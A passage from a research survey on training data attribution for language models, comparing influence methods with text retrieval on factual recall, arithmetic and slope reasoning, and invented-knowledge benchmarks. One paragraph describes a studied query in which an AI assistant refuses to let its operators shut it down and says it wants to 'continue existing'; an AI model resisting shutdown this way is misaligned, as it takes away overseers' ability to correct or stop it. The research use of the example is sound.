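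BM25's lead on real facts therefore depends a good deal on shared wording. *DATE-LM* (2025), a later benchmark, altered the labels in its training data so that matching words no longer identified the source, and the attribution methods beat BM25 on that data. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) instead added decoy documents that stay on the topic but omit the fact needed for the answer. The strongest standard search method averaged 37.3% top-ten recall, compared with 52.2% for their own scoring model. However, their task was to find the document that supports an answer, whether or not it caused the answer.

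### A test on a full pretraining corpus

Akyürek and colleagues assumed that a good method should rank text that states the fact first. Chang and colleagues tested that assumption by also measuring how the retrieved text affects the model. They trained a model with eight billion weights on two passes through C4, which contains 160 billion tokens of English web text. They wrote prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:" for 97 kinds of fact.

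The test set had 5,415 facts, each linking two names. The number of passages in which both names appear ranged from fewer than ten to as many as a million, and the facts were spread fairly evenly across that range. Chang and colleagues limited the number of facts that all their models got wrong. As a result, the large model correctly answered about 71% of the test set, compared with 32% of the full collection.

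For each fact, they retrieved ten passages with TrackStar, their influence method, and ten with BM25. They also used Gecko, which ranks passages by similarity of meaning. C4 has no labels for facts, so they relied on the second language model's judgements. About one in eight of those judgements was wrong.

They measured influence with the tail-patch score, which here is the rise in the correct answer's probability after one extra training step from the finished model. The score is averaged over the ten passages and all facts. A score of +2 means an answer with a probability of 30% would typically rise to about 32%.

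They ran the same comparison on the Wikipedia sentences in T-REx, where labels show which sentences state each fact.

| Source of the text | MRR, C4 | Tail-patch, C4 | MRR, Wikipedia | Tail-patch, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrackStar | 0.338 | +2.11 | 0.365 | +0.90 |
| BM25 | 0.687 | +0.83 | 0.592 | +0.41 |
| Gecko | 0.636 | +0.54 | 0.620 | +0.31 |
| Labelled fact-stating sentences | – | – | – | +0.52 |

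BM25 was about twice as good at finding text that states the fact, but TrackStar's passages raised the answer's probability two and a half times as much. The order was the same with two other sets of prompts on the Wikipedia sentences, and when only the top passage counted (TrackStar scored +1.90 and the labelled sentences +0.89).

The sentences in the last row of the table state the fact, yet they moved the model less than TrackStar's choices did. TrackStar picked the ten sentences with the highest estimated effect out of 19.6 million, whereas nobody selected the labelled sentences for their effect. The top sentences from a huge pool could easily move the model more than the average sentence from a small one, even if stating the fact helps a great deal. TrackStar's lists also contain many fact-stating sentences, and the averages do not show how much of the rise came from those.

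The results support the claim that influential passages state the relevant fact far more often than chance would predict, but not the stronger claim that most of them do. For 51.5% of facts, TrackStar's top ten out of 365 million passages included at least one that stated the fact. The figure for BM25 was 84.5%.

### What the other influential passages contain

Chang and colleagues sorted the passages TrackStar retrieved by their relation to the query and by how often the fact's two names occur together in C4. Passages matched the query best for moderately common facts, whose names occur together 100 to 1,000 times. Close to 40% of the passages for these facts stated the fact, and another 40% contained at least part of one of the names. Across all facts, 62% of passages contained at least part of the answer.

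For rarer facts, partial matches made up more of the list. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye, an Ethiopian marathon runner, died in Addis Ababa. The top passage for this query is a biography of Alemayehu Mariam, a Californian professor who writes about Ethiopia, and the next is a comment on a song about Addis Ababa by the singer Alemayehu Eshete. Neither passage mentions the runner, but together they connect his first name to Ethiopia and its capital, which is enough for a good guess. Similarly, for the query about the language of Lars Johansson, the top passage is a family record about a Lars Johan Larsson who married a Sofia Johansdotter.

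Other passages may make an answer more likely in general. The model answered one query with "English" when the right answer was "French", and one of the top passages for that query is a web page that repeats "Sorry, this entry is only available in" followed by lists of languages that include English. A model trained on many passages where "English" follows a prompt about language may favour that answer when it has learned nothing more specific.

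A few passages, like the one about the man born in Amsterdam, support the answer in more than one step. Others share only a sentence form with the prompt. For "Disneyland is named after", the top passage states that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw. Such passages would probably be more common without TrackStar's correction for shared wording. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) gives a reason to expect them. It found high gradient similarity between tasks with the same answer format, even when the subject differed, and almost none between tasks with different formats.

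Finally, some of the passages look like errors. The top result for the city where Cadillac was founded is an announcement for a podcast about nostalgia for the 1990s. Chang and colleagues suspect that long or repetitive passages can get high scores from many weak similarities, especially if better passages score low because of saturation.

Saturation is also one likely reason fact-stating passages are less frequent for the most common facts, those with at least 10,000 joint occurrences. But part of the drop comes from faulty queries, such as one about which country "City" is in.

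### Wrong answers and larger models

Attribution also applies to wrong answers, which could come from a page with false information or from the model guessing. Chang and colleagues looked for passages that had raised the probability of the large model's wrong answers on the 1,592 facts in the sample that it got wrong.

For 28.5% of these answers, at least one of the top ten passages stated the model's answer. Many of those answers were acceptable. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor where the answer key had "comedian", and placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom where the key had Australia, although both countries have a Victoria Park. Only 7.1% of all the passages stated the wrong answer, and far more matched part of a name. This suggests that the model was mostly guessing from associations rather than repeating false statements. People who hope to correct a model by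 deleting the page where it learned an error may therefore often find no such page.

Chang and colleagues also trained models with 154 million and one billion weights on the same text in the same order. Influence matched relevance more closely in larger models and later in training, as measured by TrackStar's MRR. The researchers took this as a sign that more capable models rely more on text that states the fact.

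This explanation is plausible, but there may be another. Larger models' gradients may separate individual facts more cleanly, which would make fact-stating text easier for a method to find even if larger and smaller models learn from the same kinds of text. It is also unclear how far the trend continues. The largest of the three models is small by current standards, and on that model the labelled sentences still had less effect than TrackStar's choices.

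### What the tail-patch score measures

The finding that influence and relevance differ depends heavily on the tail-patch score, which may favor TrackStar. Gradient similarity estimates the effect of taking one training step on a document, and the tail-patch score measures that effect. TrackStar ranks documents using a refined version of this estimate, calculated on the same finished model, while BM25 uses no information about the model. TrackStar is therefore likely to do better on this measure.

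The test is not circular, however, because it takes an actual training step and the prediction can fail. On C4, it did fail for the method closest to plain gradient similarity. Ranking by the dot product of unscaled gradients gave a tail-patch score of only +0.04, compared with +0.83 for BM25. Scaling the gradients to length 1 raised the score to +1.95. The optimizer may contribute to this difference, in addition to the noise in the raw scores. The experiments used Adafactor, which in its standard form caps large updates. If the cap applied to most of these steps, every passage moved the weights about equally far, and only the direction of its gradient mattered.

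Some evidence shows that the tail-patch score agrees with retraining. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) compared it with the linear datamodeling score, which is based on retraining. The two scores rose together almost linearly across many versions of the gradient methods on GPT-2, a small model. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) also checked the tail-patch score against full retraining and judged it meaningful.

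In *LoRIF*, the method furthest from the line was RepSim, which compares activations. The researchers suspect this is because it does not use gradients. The tail-patch score therefore seems reliable for comparing gradient methods with each other, but less reliable for comparing a gradient method with another kind of method, such as TrackStar with BM25.

*LoRIF* also hints that better influence estimates find more relevant text. On a model with seven billion weights, the new method's best setting had a tail-patch score of 0.99, against 0.55 for an older gradient method called LoGRA. A language model rated the top training example for each query from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.04 for the new method and 2.49 for LoGRA. The examples came from fine-tuning, and the queries were not limited to facts. If the pattern holds for facts in pretraining, part of the gap between influence and relevance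 in Chang and colleagues' results comes from imperfect estimates.

A more basic limit is that the tail-patch score measures the effect of further exposure to a document, not the document's effect during training. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes the score as a measure of "direct, causal impact", which is accurate only for the extra training step. The model had already been trained on every C4 passage twice, so the score measures the effect of a third exposure. The Wikipedia sentences came from a separate collection, so the comparison with labelled sentences is even weaker evidence of how the model learned its facts.

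Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) make this distinction more generally in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*. They argue that someone who has only the finished model can measure how sensitive it is to an example now, but not how much the example contributed. Their standard for measuring sensitivity is to compare further training on the full dataset with further training without the example, averaging the difference over many random orders. The tail-patch score is simpler because it trains only once, on the document alone. They also found that the simplest gradient methods sometimes predict the effect of a little further training well, but do worse as that training continues. Similarly, a rise in probability after one step might disappear after a thousand steps on other text.

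The gap between present sensitivity and past contribution is probably largest for facts the model knows well. Chang and colleagues' split by whether the model already answered correctly fits this:

| Wikipedia text | Tail-patch, facts the model got right | Tail-patch, facts the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| TrackStar's choices | +0.69 | +1.42 |
| Labelled fact-stating sentences | +0.32 | +1.10 |

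TrackStar's sentences had more than twice the effect of the labelled ones for facts the model already knew, but only 1.3 times the effect for facts it did not know. Both scores are higher in the right-hand column because any text has more room to raise a low probability, but the labelled sentences gained proportionally more. This is what one would expect if plain statements of a fact have most of their effect before the model learns it. Tests on the finished model are run too late to measure that earlier effect.

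The opposite inference is also unsafe. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) points out that the examples that have influenced a model most so far are not necessarily the ones it should be trained on next.

The tail-patch score also doesn't distinguish between raising the probability of the correct answer specifically and raising the probability of all answers of that type. A passage about Lima might raise the probability of "Poland" in the Warsaw query by making country names in general more likely, which would raise "Hungary" too. The score correctly counts this as influence on "Poland", but the passage has not helped the model choose between countries. Measuring the rise for a few wrong answers of the same type would separate the two effects.

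### Counting documents across a corpus

Other researchers count how often certain names or phrases occur in the training text, rather than ranking individual documents, and test whether those counts affect the model's answers. Two papers from 2022 established this approach.

In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) studied BERT and similar models, which fill in blanks instead of continuing a text. They suspected that these models used shortcuts, and tested for three. A model might ignore the word "born" and answer "Chicago" when asked where Barack Obama was born, if his name appears with "Chicago" more often than with any other city. It might also repeat a sentence memorised word for word, or choose the answer that most often accompanies a phrase, whatever the subject.

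Changing the counts and retraining 32 models would have been too expensive, so Elazar and colleagues estimated the effect from existing data. They drew a causal graph, a diagram of which quantities affect which, to work out what to hold constant. For the Obama shortcut, they took the two objects that appear most often with a subject and compared how often the model predicted each one. They kept the subject and prompt the same and adjusted for how many sentences each object shared with the subject.

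They also included prompts for which the usual object should not be the answer, such as "Paris is not the capital of". On this mix, a model that always answered correctly would show an effect of only 0.23 percentage points.

The effect was 18.5 points for the base version of BERT and averaged 17.8 points over 25 copies trained from different random seeds. Models with random weights showed almost no effect. Word-for-word memorisation had a smaller effect, between 3 and 6 points. The results varied between relations, from about 58 points for capitals to nearly zero for occupations. One model, a version of RoBERTa trained for the study, behaved differently, with an effect of 5.8 points for the subject and 16.6 points for the phrase.

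These figures depend on the causal graph being complete, and Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that an unmeasured cause could bias them. For some of the special prompts, the analysis may also count a failure to process "not" as reliance on co-occurrence. For example, a model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France but does not process the "not" would answer "France". Even so, the results indicate that text can shape factual answers just by mentioning two names together. A passage that mentions both names without stating the fact is therefore not necessarily an error in an influence ranking.

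In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) asked how many documents a model needs before it can answer a question. They used software to identify the people, places and things mentioned in 2.1 terabytes of training text. For a question such as where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence, which they called relevant documents. A hand check of 300 of these documents found that 33% contained enough to answer the question, another 27% contained something useful, and roughly 40% were not relevant.

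Accuracy rose steeply with the number of relevant training documents. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of quiz questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. Humans answering a similar set of questions were most accurate on those with the fewest documents, so the rare questions were not simply harder.

Kandpal and colleagues then trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on C4, deleted all the documents relevant to a sample of questions, and trained a new model on the rest. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion, but barely changed on those with few, which neither model could answer well.

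This is direct evidence that the deleted text mattered, but the experiment was crude. The deletions removed about 30% of C4, and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps. Kandpal and colleagues tried to account for this by looking only at questions whose documents they had deleted, but that does not remove the effect of shorter training. To control for it, they could have compared the drop with the one on questions whose documents were still in the corpus. They report that the second model was only slightly worse overall, so the shorter training probably explains little of the drop. They also deleted every document that mentioned both names, so the experiment cannot distinguish the effect of stating the fact from the effect of mentioning the two names together. In 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues adapted this design to remove individual sentences that name both entities instead of whole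 documents, and tested only facts with at least ten such sentences.

In the 2022 paper, Kandpal and colleagues estimated from the trend across BLOOM models that matching human accuracy on rare facts would take more than 10¹⁸ weights. That estimate assumed that only size would change, and it now looks outdated, but the problem remains. In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) still list rare knowledge as an open challenge and argue that current evaluations hide failures on it.

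Kandpal and colleagues' results on rare facts seem to conflict with Chang and colleagues'. Kandpal and colleagues found that when fewer than five documents mentioned both names, the number that mentioned only one had no relation to accuracy. Yet partial matches are especially prominent in TrackStar's rankings for rare facts. The type of question may explain the difference. Many of Chang and colleagues' prompts ask for a country, a language or a city, which a model can often guess from a person's name. Answers to quiz questions, which Kandpal and colleagues used, usually can't be guessed this way, so text about only one of the entities is of little use.

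The two studies also differ on the most common facts. Models answer these facts best, and their accuracy on them falls most when the supporting documents are removed. Yet an influence ranking for these facts contains fewer passages that state the answer. Both findings can be true because a group of documents can be indispensable even when each one adds very little, as with the thousand pages about Warsaw.

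## Arithmetic and other reasoning: documents that show a procedure

If a model answers (7 − 4) × 7 from memorised results, pages that contain 7 − 4 = 3 and 3 × 7 = 21 should be among the most influential training text. If it instead uses procedural knowledge, pages that show how to solve other arithmetic problems should be about as influential. Influence rankings can therefore provide evidence about how a model reasons and where its answers come from.

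### More abstract matches in larger models

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues found early signs that large models draw on more than surface matches. They ranked training passages for four models with 810 million to 52 billion weights, using queries that included facts, code, maths problems and role play. In one query, an AI assistant refuses to let its operators shut it down and says it would prefer to "continue existing". For the smallest model, the top 20 passages shared short strings of words with this answer but had little to do with its meaning. One was a news item about an Israeli government that had "no right to continue existing". For the largest model, the top passage was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer pleads with its crew to stay. Matches for programming and mathematical reasoning also became more abstract in larger models.

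Grosse and colleagues plotted the influence scores for eight queries and found that no passage scored above 1. A score of 1 means that adding one copy of a passage would raise the log probability of the whole answer by 1, which multiplies its probability by about 2.7. They therefore concluded that the model had learned these answers from many examples together.

They also found that a passage had a significant influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the answer. When the order was reversed, the influence fell almost to zero. For arithmetic, this suggests that a page with the right numbers in the wrong order, such as "21 = 3 × 7", might do little to help a model produce 21 after reading "3 × 7".

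Grosse and colleagues mostly left out passages whose influence came from just a few tokens, because these often seemed irrelevant, so the published lists look tidier than the raw rankings. They do not know whether the influence of such passages is real or an error.

### A comparison of reasoning and recall

Ruis and colleagues presented a more systematic test at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. In a post about the work, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) say they began the project expecting that models might be reusing answers they had already seen, and that the results surprised them.

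The researchers studied two of Cohere's Command R models, one with seven billion weights (7B) and one with 35 billion (35B), both trained on the same text. They sampled six 512-token passages from every training batch, five million in total, and used EK-FAC to rank them all for each query.

Each model received 40 factual queries and 40 reasoning queries, with 20 reasoning queries for each of two tasks. Both models had to find the slope of a line through two points, which is the change in y divided by the change in x. The 7B model also did two-step sums like (7 − 4) × 7, and the 35B model solved equations like 5x + 21 = 91. Both were prompted to think step by step, so they wrote out their working, called a chain of thought, before the answer. The influence scores cover both the working and the final answer.

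### Searching for the answers

For each query, Ruis and colleagues looked for the answer in the 500 most influential passages, the top 0.01%. A larger model, Command R+, flagged possible matches, and the researchers checked them by hand. A factual answer had to appear in full in one passage. For reasoning queries, they also counted answers whose steps appeared in separate passages, such as 7 − 4 = 3 in one and 3 × 7 = 21 in another.

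| Result | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual queries with the answer in the top 500 | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning queries with the answer in the top 500 | 7.4% | 0% |
| Slope queries with a slope-finding procedure in the top 100 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Ruis and colleagues explain in their post that the percentages cover only the queries each model answered correctly. For the 7B model, the percentages correspond to 11 of 20 factual queries and 2 of 27 reasoning queries. The two models' factual percentages are not comparable, because the 35B model was asked more obscure questions, such as the year the Beinecke Library opened.

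Answers missing from the top 500 passages might have been missing from the whole sample, so the researchers searched part of the sample for them. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic queries, they found passages with the result of at least one step. This is fairly good evidence that the 7B model was not relying on memorised results for small sums, since the results were available and mostly had little influence.

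The evidence is much more limited for slopes and equations, where the same search found the results of only three steps. These were the 35B model's only reasoning tasks, so its 0% is weak evidence about whether it would have relied on such passages if the sample had contained more of them.

An appendix presents the numbers in a way that narrows the gap between facts and reasoning. For the 7B model, Ruis and colleagues found 43 passages with the result of a reasoning step, and 9 of them ranked in the top 0.02%, compared with 35 of the 73 passages with a factual answer. For the 35B model, 4 of 7 passages with reasoning steps ranked that high, compared with 15 of 17 with facts. These shares are probably too high, because the researchers searched the top of the rankings more thoroughly than the rest. Even so, passages with the result of a step reached the top far more often than a random passage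 would.

Those passages may have ranked highly for other reasons, though. A worksheet on the order of operations contained the result of 5 − 3 and ranked second for the query (5 − 3) × 12. It was also in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic queries, so that one result probably doesn't explain its influence. By contrast, the article stating that housefly larvae are called maggots ranked sixth for the 35B model on the question about that fact, and was not in the top ten for any other question.

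### What the influential passages contain

Many of the top passages for slope questions show how to do the calculation. One is a JavaScript function that computes (y2 − y1)/(x2 − x1), and another is an exam question with the formula among its options. Ruis and colleagues found 20 such passages by hand, 7 with code and 13 with equations.

In the 35B model's rankings, the same eight passages accounted for all 51 appearances of a slope-finding procedure in the top 100. The 20 slope queries differ mainly in their numbers, so finding a procedure for all of them is closer to one result repeated than to 20 independent results. The result is still striking, because each top 100 came from five million passages.

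The other tasks fit the idea of procedural knowledge less neatly. Command R+ labelled how each of the top 500 passages related to its query. For arithmetic, it labelled nearly half as doing similar operations on numbers of a different size, which fits the idea well. For linear equations, the most common label was for maths that contains linear equations without solving them. Command R+ sometimes applied this label twice to one passage, but used it more than five times as often as the label for maths that solves an equation. Passages with unsolved equations could teach a model the notation, but they don't show how to reach an answer.

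Computer code was also over-represented. Passages from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that the researchers group with code, were at least 50 times as common in the top 50 for reasoning queries as in the training text. But code was similarly over-represented among the passages that most lowered the probability of the answer, and for control queries that required no reasoning. Code has a large effect on these answers, but the rankings do not show that it mostly helps or that its effect is specific to reasoning.

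### Whether the same passages matter for different numbers

A passage that teaches a method should help with any question that uses the method, whatever the numbers. To test this, Ruis and colleagues calculated the correlation between the influence scores of each pair of queries across all five million passages. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. For the 7B model, the correlation averaged 0.32 between two slope queries and 0.06 between two factual queries.

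Slope queries also look more alike than factual queries do, so the researchers wrote control queries that resemble the reasoning queries but require no reasoning. One was "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?" Its average correlation with the slope queries was only 0.05. For each kind of query, the researchers then found the highest correlation with a query of another kind and counted how many pairs of the same kind exceeded it.

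| Kind of query | Model | Pairs above the highest correlation with another kind | Highest correlation within the kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 35B | 138 of 190 | 0.96 |
| Slopes | 7B | 120 of 190 | 0.88 |
| Two-step arithmetic | 7B | 84 of 190 | 0.96 |
| Linear equations | 35B | 34 of 190 | 0.95 |
| Facts | 7B | 5 of 780 | 0.63 |
| Facts | 35B | 0 of 780 | – |

Ruis and colleagues conclude that superficial features mainly explain the correlations for linear equations. They point out that the 35B model is also less reliable at this task. For the model to reach 80% accuracy, they had to use only equations with a positive solution and call the unknown x.

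Formatting also affects the correlations for the other tasks. Two slope answers from the 35B model that differed only in their numbers had a correlation of 0.89. Two from the 7B model used the same method and reached the same slope, −22, but one had fewer line breaks, and their correlation was 0.55. Two control queries, one about children on a bus and one about marbles in a jar, had a correlation of 0.38, which is above the 7B model's average for slopes. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the correlations reflect both the method and the formatting, and are highest when both match.

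A passage's influence score is g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z), so if two queries have nearly the same gradient g(q), every passage gets nearly the same score for both, whatever it contains. A high correlation between the scores therefore shows that the two queries' gradients are alike. They could be alike because the answers share a method or because they share most of their words, and it is hard to tell which from the scores. A worked slope answer is largely stock phrases such as "Slope = (change in y) / (change in x)", with a few numbers that vary.

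The control queries do not settle this, because they resemble the prompts of the reasoning queries but lack the worked answers. A stricter control would keep the answer's layout and change the calculation, for instance by dividing the change in x by the change in y. Another option would be to measure influence on the digits alone. Ruis and colleagues observe that the numbers hardly seem to affect the correlations.

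The correlation between the two models' scores also averaged only 0.02 across the 36 prompts that both models answered. The highest was 0.19, for the prompt about the capital of Belgium, even though both models gave exactly the same answer. Ruis and colleagues infer that the larger model relies on very different data, in line with the more abstract matches that Grosse and colleagues saw. But much of each score could also be noise or specific to one model's weights. The slope-finding passages are a partial exception, since six of them ranked in the top 100 for both models.

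### Influence per nat

Ruis and colleagues also compared how strongly individual passages affect each kind of answer. Raw scores would not be comparable, because a worked solution is much longer than a one-line fact. They therefore divided each score by the information in the answer, measured in nats. An answer to which the model gives probability p contains −ln p nats, which equals the total loss over its tokens. For example, an answer with a probability of 5% contains about 3 nats, so a passage that raises its log probability by 0.03 has an influence of 0.01 per nat.

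On average, passages had less influence per nat on reasoning answers than on factual ones, and their influence varied less from query to query. The difference was larger for the 35B model. The researchers think this is because the models rely less on any particular passage when they reason and draw on more general material.

However, the control queries, which require neither recall nor reasoning, also had higher and more variable influence than the reasoning queries. High influence per nat is therefore not specific to recalling facts. It might have more to do with the length or style of the answer.

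For the 35B model, influence was more concentrated at the top of the ranking for reasoning than for factual answers. The researchers expected the opposite, because recall might depend on a few specific passages. They suggest that a model may have to see a fact many times to memorise it, which would spread the influence over more passages. They also consider noise as an explanation. For the slope query with the most concentrated influence, the top passage was about a lunar eclipse seen from an island in Kiribati. The concentration measure adds little to the case for procedural knowledge.

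### The possibility that the decisive passages were missing

Ruis and colleagues note that the models might instead rely for reasoning on passages so rare that a sample of 2.5 billion tokens contained none that mattered much for any of the reasoning queries. The low influence scores and missing answers would then result from the sampling, and analyzing the full corpus might show that the models were retrieving answers after all.

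They consider this unlikely. The influential passages they found are clearly relevant to the tasks, and the sample contained the results of many steps, but these were not influential. The correlations were highly significant and mostly absent for the control queries. They add that a model would hardly need rare documents to learn to subtract and multiply small numbers.

These replies are convincing for the two-step sums. Text containing 7 − 4 = 3 is common, so if the 7B model depended on it, more of it should have reached the top of the rankings. The replies are weaker for slopes, where a step might be 19 − 62 = −43 and the sample contained few of the results. For those queries, the main evidence is that slope-finding passages ranked highly. This shows that the passages made the worked answers more likely, but the model could also have drawn on memorised results from text outside the sample.

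### What the calculation leaves out

These scores, like those of Grosse and colleagues, leave out the attention weights, which could matter more for reasoning than for facts. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues found that attention layers often carry the most transferable information from procedural data, which is data generated by simple algorithms. If models also store much of what they learn about arithmetic in attention, the low influence per nat could partly result from leaving those weights out. Ruis and colleagues suggest that attention may handle the specific numbers, but leave the question to future work.

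They also ranked only pretraining text, although the answers came from models that had been further trained on instructions and responses. They justify this with earlier work suggesting that such fine-tuning mostly strengthens abilities a model already has. That argument is reasonable for the ability to subtract, but weaker for the layout of the working, which a model could easily learn from fine-tuning examples and which clearly affects the correlations. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* uses synthetic reasoning tasks to separate the effects of the training stages, because ordinary training pipelines obscure them.

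Influence scores also measure a passage's effect on the probability of an answer, not on its correctness. Influence functions need a quantity that varies smoothly, so Ruis and colleagues used the log probability of whatever the model wrote. In one of their examples, both models took sensible steps to find a slope but got the sign wrong. A passage that made this response more likely would still count as a positive influence.

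To test whether influence on probability carries over to accuracy, they fine-tuned a 7B model on 8,000 examples from DROP, a reading test that involves skills such as counting and subtraction. Then they removed some of the examples and fine-tuned the original model again, five times for each condition. Average accuracy was 57% after removing 2,000 random examples, 43% after removing the 2,000 that gradient similarity ranked highest, and 38% after removing the 2,000 that EK-FAC ranked highest. The effect was similar but smaller on a multiple-choice reading test.

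These results are encouraging, but the removed examples came from the same exercise as the test questions, so tracing answers to them is much easier than tracing slope calculations to a single JavaScript function. Ruis and colleagues did not repeat the test on pretraining text because it would have required too much computation. They did not check whether a model retrained without the slope-finding passages could still find slopes, so the claim that procedural knowledge drives reasoning depends on estimated influence.

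### Harder problems and retraining

In *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025) applied EK-FAC to fine-tuning data for harder problems. They fine-tuned a model with eight billion weights on a mixture of maths and programming exercises. Maths examples had the most influence on maths answers, but some code examples also had considerable influence. Maths examples also helped with code, and symbolic problems that introduce an unknown such as x helped the most. By contrast, Ruis and colleagues report in their post that they found no evidence that models generalise from one type of reasoning problem to another, such as from linear equations to slopes.

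They then studied long chains of thought, in which a model may write thousands of words, check its work and change course. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 17,000 such solutions written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Difficult maths and programming problems had the most influence on maths answers, while easy programming problems had the most influence on code. To test this, they replaced easy maths problems with hard ones and hard programming problems with easy ones, without changing the size of the dataset, and retrained. They also tried the reverse.

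| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.0% | 6.7% | 77.2% | 33.8% |
| Harder maths, easier code | 20.0% | 16.7% | 78.2% | 35.3% |
| Easier maths, harder code | 13.0% | 10.0% | 76.4% | 30.0% |

The new mixture did best on all four tests, as the influence scores had suggested. The AIME score that doubled, from 10% to 20%, rose by only three correct answers, because AIME, an American school mathematics competition, has 30 problems a year. The reversed mixture, which should have done worst, also beat the original on both AIME tests. The clearest support for the influence scores is on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, where the reversed mixture lowered the score by 3.8 points. With a 14-billion-weight model, the new mixture raised the LiveCodeBench score by only 0.2 points.

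Kou and colleagues also measured the influence of individual sentences by deleting them from a training example and recalculating its score. Passages exploring another approach after reaching the right answer had a positive influence on both maths and code, though other researchers had dismissed such passages as overthinking. When Kou and colleagues cut them from the whole dataset and retrained, the score on MATH500 fell from 77.2% to 73.8%, and on LiveCodeBench from 33.8% to 32.0%. They compared this only with training on the full dataset, so some of the drop may come from having less training text.

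In the most influential maths solutions, the words that mattered most were often connectors such as "Wait", "However" and "Therefore". In code, they were often pieces of syntax and headings. None of these carry information about a particular answer, which fits the view that models learn a way of working. But as with the slope queries, it is hard to tell a method from a style, because a connector can be part of either.

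These retraining experiments show that influence scores can help choose fine-tuning data for reasoning. They do not confirm the pattern Ruis and colleagues reported for pretraining. Nearly every fine-tuning example is a worked solution, so the experiments could not compare text that shows a method with text that only contains an answer.

Other retraining evidence also suggests that text can improve a skill without containing any relevant answers. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trained models first on abstract sequences generated by simple algorithms, then on ordinary language, code or mathematics. The first stage improved what the models learned in the second. In one test of finding an item hidden in a long input, it reports that training on sequences of balanced brackets raised accuracy from 10% to 98%. A search for relevant content would not select these sequences, because they contain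 no facts or worked sums. However, they are very different from a page that explains slopes, and the experiment does not show which data ordinary models learned arithmetic from.

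## Experiments in which the source of the knowledge is known

When an irrelevant-looking document tops an influence ranking, it is hard to tell whether the ranking is wrong, because nobody knows the correct ranking for ordinary training text. Researchers can avoid this problem by controlling where the knowledge comes from. They can invent a fact and write the only training documents that state it, which a good method should then find. Or they can delete one kind of text from the corpus, train a second model on the rest, and see what it fails to learn.

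### Invented functions and sorting rules

In October 2026, Yu and colleagues released CATT, a benchmark built on invented knowledge. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion weights, on documents about functions that each always return the same value. Each function and each value is a new token in the model's vocabulary, so nothing in its earlier training could have supplied the answers. Another language model wrote the documents, which are about 140 words each and include tutorials, test files and cheat sheets. Each query, such as "The output of f7(67) is", uses a wording and a number that appear in none of the documents.

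They also taught the model sorting rules. Under one rule, a suitcase goes to the Birch queue if it has a red strap and to the Cedar queue if it doesn't, whatever its other properties. The query describes an item with an unfamiliar noun and a new combination of properties, so the model has to apply the rule rather than repeat an example.

The main experiments used 50 facts, each stated in 1 to 50 documents. They measured recall, which for a fact stated in 50 documents is the share of those documents that a method ranks in its top 50. A random ranking would score about 0.02.

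With one document per function, TRAK's recall was 0.88 and EK-FAC's was 0.70. With 50 documents per function, TRAK's fell to 0.07 and EK-FAC's to 0.45. Most of the other gradient methods did badly throughout, including TrackStar, although the version tested lacked two of the corrections in Chang and colleagues' original.

Yu and colleagues attribute the decline to redundancy, but less repetition of each document and TRAK's compression also contributed. Training length was roughly constant, so the model saw each document 200 times when there was one per function and 4 times when there were 50. The compression mattered a good deal. When TRAK kept about 127,000 numbers per gradient instead of 4,000, its recall with 50 documents was 0.51.

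They then added distractors, one for every document about a function. A distractor is a single line such as "The output of g7(23) is v7", where g7 is a different function from the f7 in the query. TRAK now ranked a distractor first for every query, and its recall fell to zero, while EK-FAC's fell to an average of 0.06.

The benchmark counts this as a failure, since no distractor mentions f7. But the line copies the query's wording and ends in the correct answer, v7, so training on it could easily make v7 more likely after "The output of". Some distractors may therefore be correctly ranked fairly high under the definition of influence. Models trained without the distractors were more accurate on average at every setting, so the distractors did not help as a group. Still, a low score on this test is weaker evidence of a bad estimate than a low score on the version without distractors.

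### Why the right documents score badly

A document's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients, so its influence score also breaks down into token scores. In a tutorial about f7, only a few tokens concern the value that the function returns. For a query about that value, the other tokens' scores are mostly noise, and together they outweigh the few that matter. Yu and colleagues call this dilution. An obvious remedy is to average only the ten highest token scores in each document.

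On its own, this helps less than one might expect, because the important tokens have small scores to begin with. By the end of fine-tuning the model predicts them almost perfectly, and the usual loss, cross-entropy or −log p, then has almost no gradient. The alternative is to compute the gradient from the log-odds:

log-odds loss = −log(p / (1 − p))

The derivative with respect to p is −1/p for cross-entropy and −1/(p(1 − p)) for the log-odds loss. The ratio of the two is 1 − p, and by the chain rule the same ratio holds for the gradients with respect to the weights:

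gradient of cross-entropy = (1 − p) × gradient of log-odds loss

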